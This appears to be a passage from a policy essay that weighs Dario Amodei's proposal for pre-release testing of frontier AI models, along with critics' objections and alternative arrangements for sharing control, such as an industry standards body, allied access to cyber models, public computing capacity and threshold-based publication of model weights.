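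Companies just above the line have better grounds for complaint. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it takes 4% of a firm's revenue of $500 million, but 0.04% of a revenue of $50 billion. A fee that rose with revenue, or public funding for the tests, would reduce the larger firms' advantage. The waiting period, by contrast, places the heaviest burden on whichever company has the most capable new model.

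In August, before Amodei published this proposal, David Sacks attacked the idea of an industry regulator that would test models before release. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling it a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicting years of delay and a Chinese victory. A deadline after which a model could go on sale unless the agency went to court would address his concern about delay. His concern about China is harder to address. Amodei himself thinks American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks. If the lead is six months and every American developer did the same, they would lose about a quarter of it. Amodei also wants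 to slow China through tighter controls on chips, rented computing and distillation, so his plan depends on those controls working.

The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in the same article, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Requiring a defined process partly answers this objection, but those officials also need to understand what they are judging. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* expresses doubt that the current administration has the technical staff to write a good safety standard soon, and reports that much of CAISI was under a stop-work order for part of 2026.

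Other critics think the companies would still have too much influence. After Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Amodei now agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. The testers' lack of independence remains a weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) reports that safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations run by the companies themselves or by outside firms they choose. It proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic's framework suggests disclosing financial ties, creating a common fund and randomly assigning evaluators to developers. If Congress made these measures compulsory, Anthropic would be much less likely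 to get a friendly auditor.

Some people who worry about AI safety consider the plan too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that the major developers already test their models, and that a company could satisfy a duty to write risk reports without revealing much. He also finds that the evaluators now inside companies lack the full access they were promised, partly because of trade secrets. Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Such a ban would remove the question of who may use these systems, but only if other countries adopted it too. It would also need inspectors with the power to look inside every large data centre.

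Lawmakers should not reject the whole proposal just because Amodei has a commercial interest in it, since a company can sincerely want a rule that also helps it. But that interest is a good reason to examine each clause. Lawmakers can check whether a rule would still make sense if a rival had written it. Mandatory testing for biological weapons passes that check more easily than any particular size threshold.

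### Other ways to share control

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the American organisation that supervises stockbrokers. Such a body could run the shared standard that RUSI favours. A common standard would make decisions easier to compare and save applicants from filling in a different form for each company. But it could also mean that an applicant refused by one company is refused by all of them. The developers could reduce that risk by agreeing on how to measure a dangerous capability but deciding separately which customers to serve, and by giving the standard's users a vote on its terms.

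Allied governments could ask for guaranteed access for their cyber defenders. An agreement might give a French hospital network or an Estonian power company a restricted cyber model on the same day as similar American organisations, and require written reasons and 90 days' notice before anyone withdrew it. Software is used across borders, so an unrepaired flaw abroad can endanger Americans too. But adding users increases the risk of misuse. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker misuse its account, the chance of at least one such breach is 18% with 200 organisations and 33% with 400. That risk may be acceptable for a hosted model, because the developer can close a misused account. A harder problem is that a president could break the agreement, and allies could do little about it unless they could withhold something in return.

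Leicht suggests that countries could bargain for access to the models by offering sites for data centres, since American developers are short of computing power and some countries have land and electricity to spare. Before construction, the developer can choose among many countries, but once it has spent billions on a building it can't move, the host has more bargaining power. That gives the developer a reason to keep its side of the deal. However, the host's advantage fades as the chips become outdated, and the US government could still forbid the developer to serve the host's citizens. Countries without spare electricity have little to offer, so this would help Norway much more than Malawi. The host would also still depend on a model it doesn't control, because owning the land under a data centre doesn't give it the model's weights.

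Public computing capacity would help people whom companies have no commercial reason to serve. A government could fund Konwinski's research commons and reserve part of it for universities, small firms and independent evaluators. Researchers could then train modest models and examine large open-weight ones without a developer's permission, though they would still need permission to study closed models. If a ministry chose the projects, it could deny its critics computing time, so the commons should have to meet the same tests as any other gatekeeper. Lotteries among qualified applicants would make favouritism harder, though the best project would sometimes lose.

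Publishing the weights of models below a danger threshold would limit restrictions to the models that need them. Independent testers could measure how much more a model helps people cause a few severe harms than public tools already do, and allow publication if the difference is small. Most models would probably qualify, and their users would no longer depend on a developer's usage policy. Since nobody can recall published weights, the testers would have to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, test it with the best available tools, and leave a margin for later improvements by others. An agency could review the threshold every six months and raise it for any capability that defenders had learned to handle.
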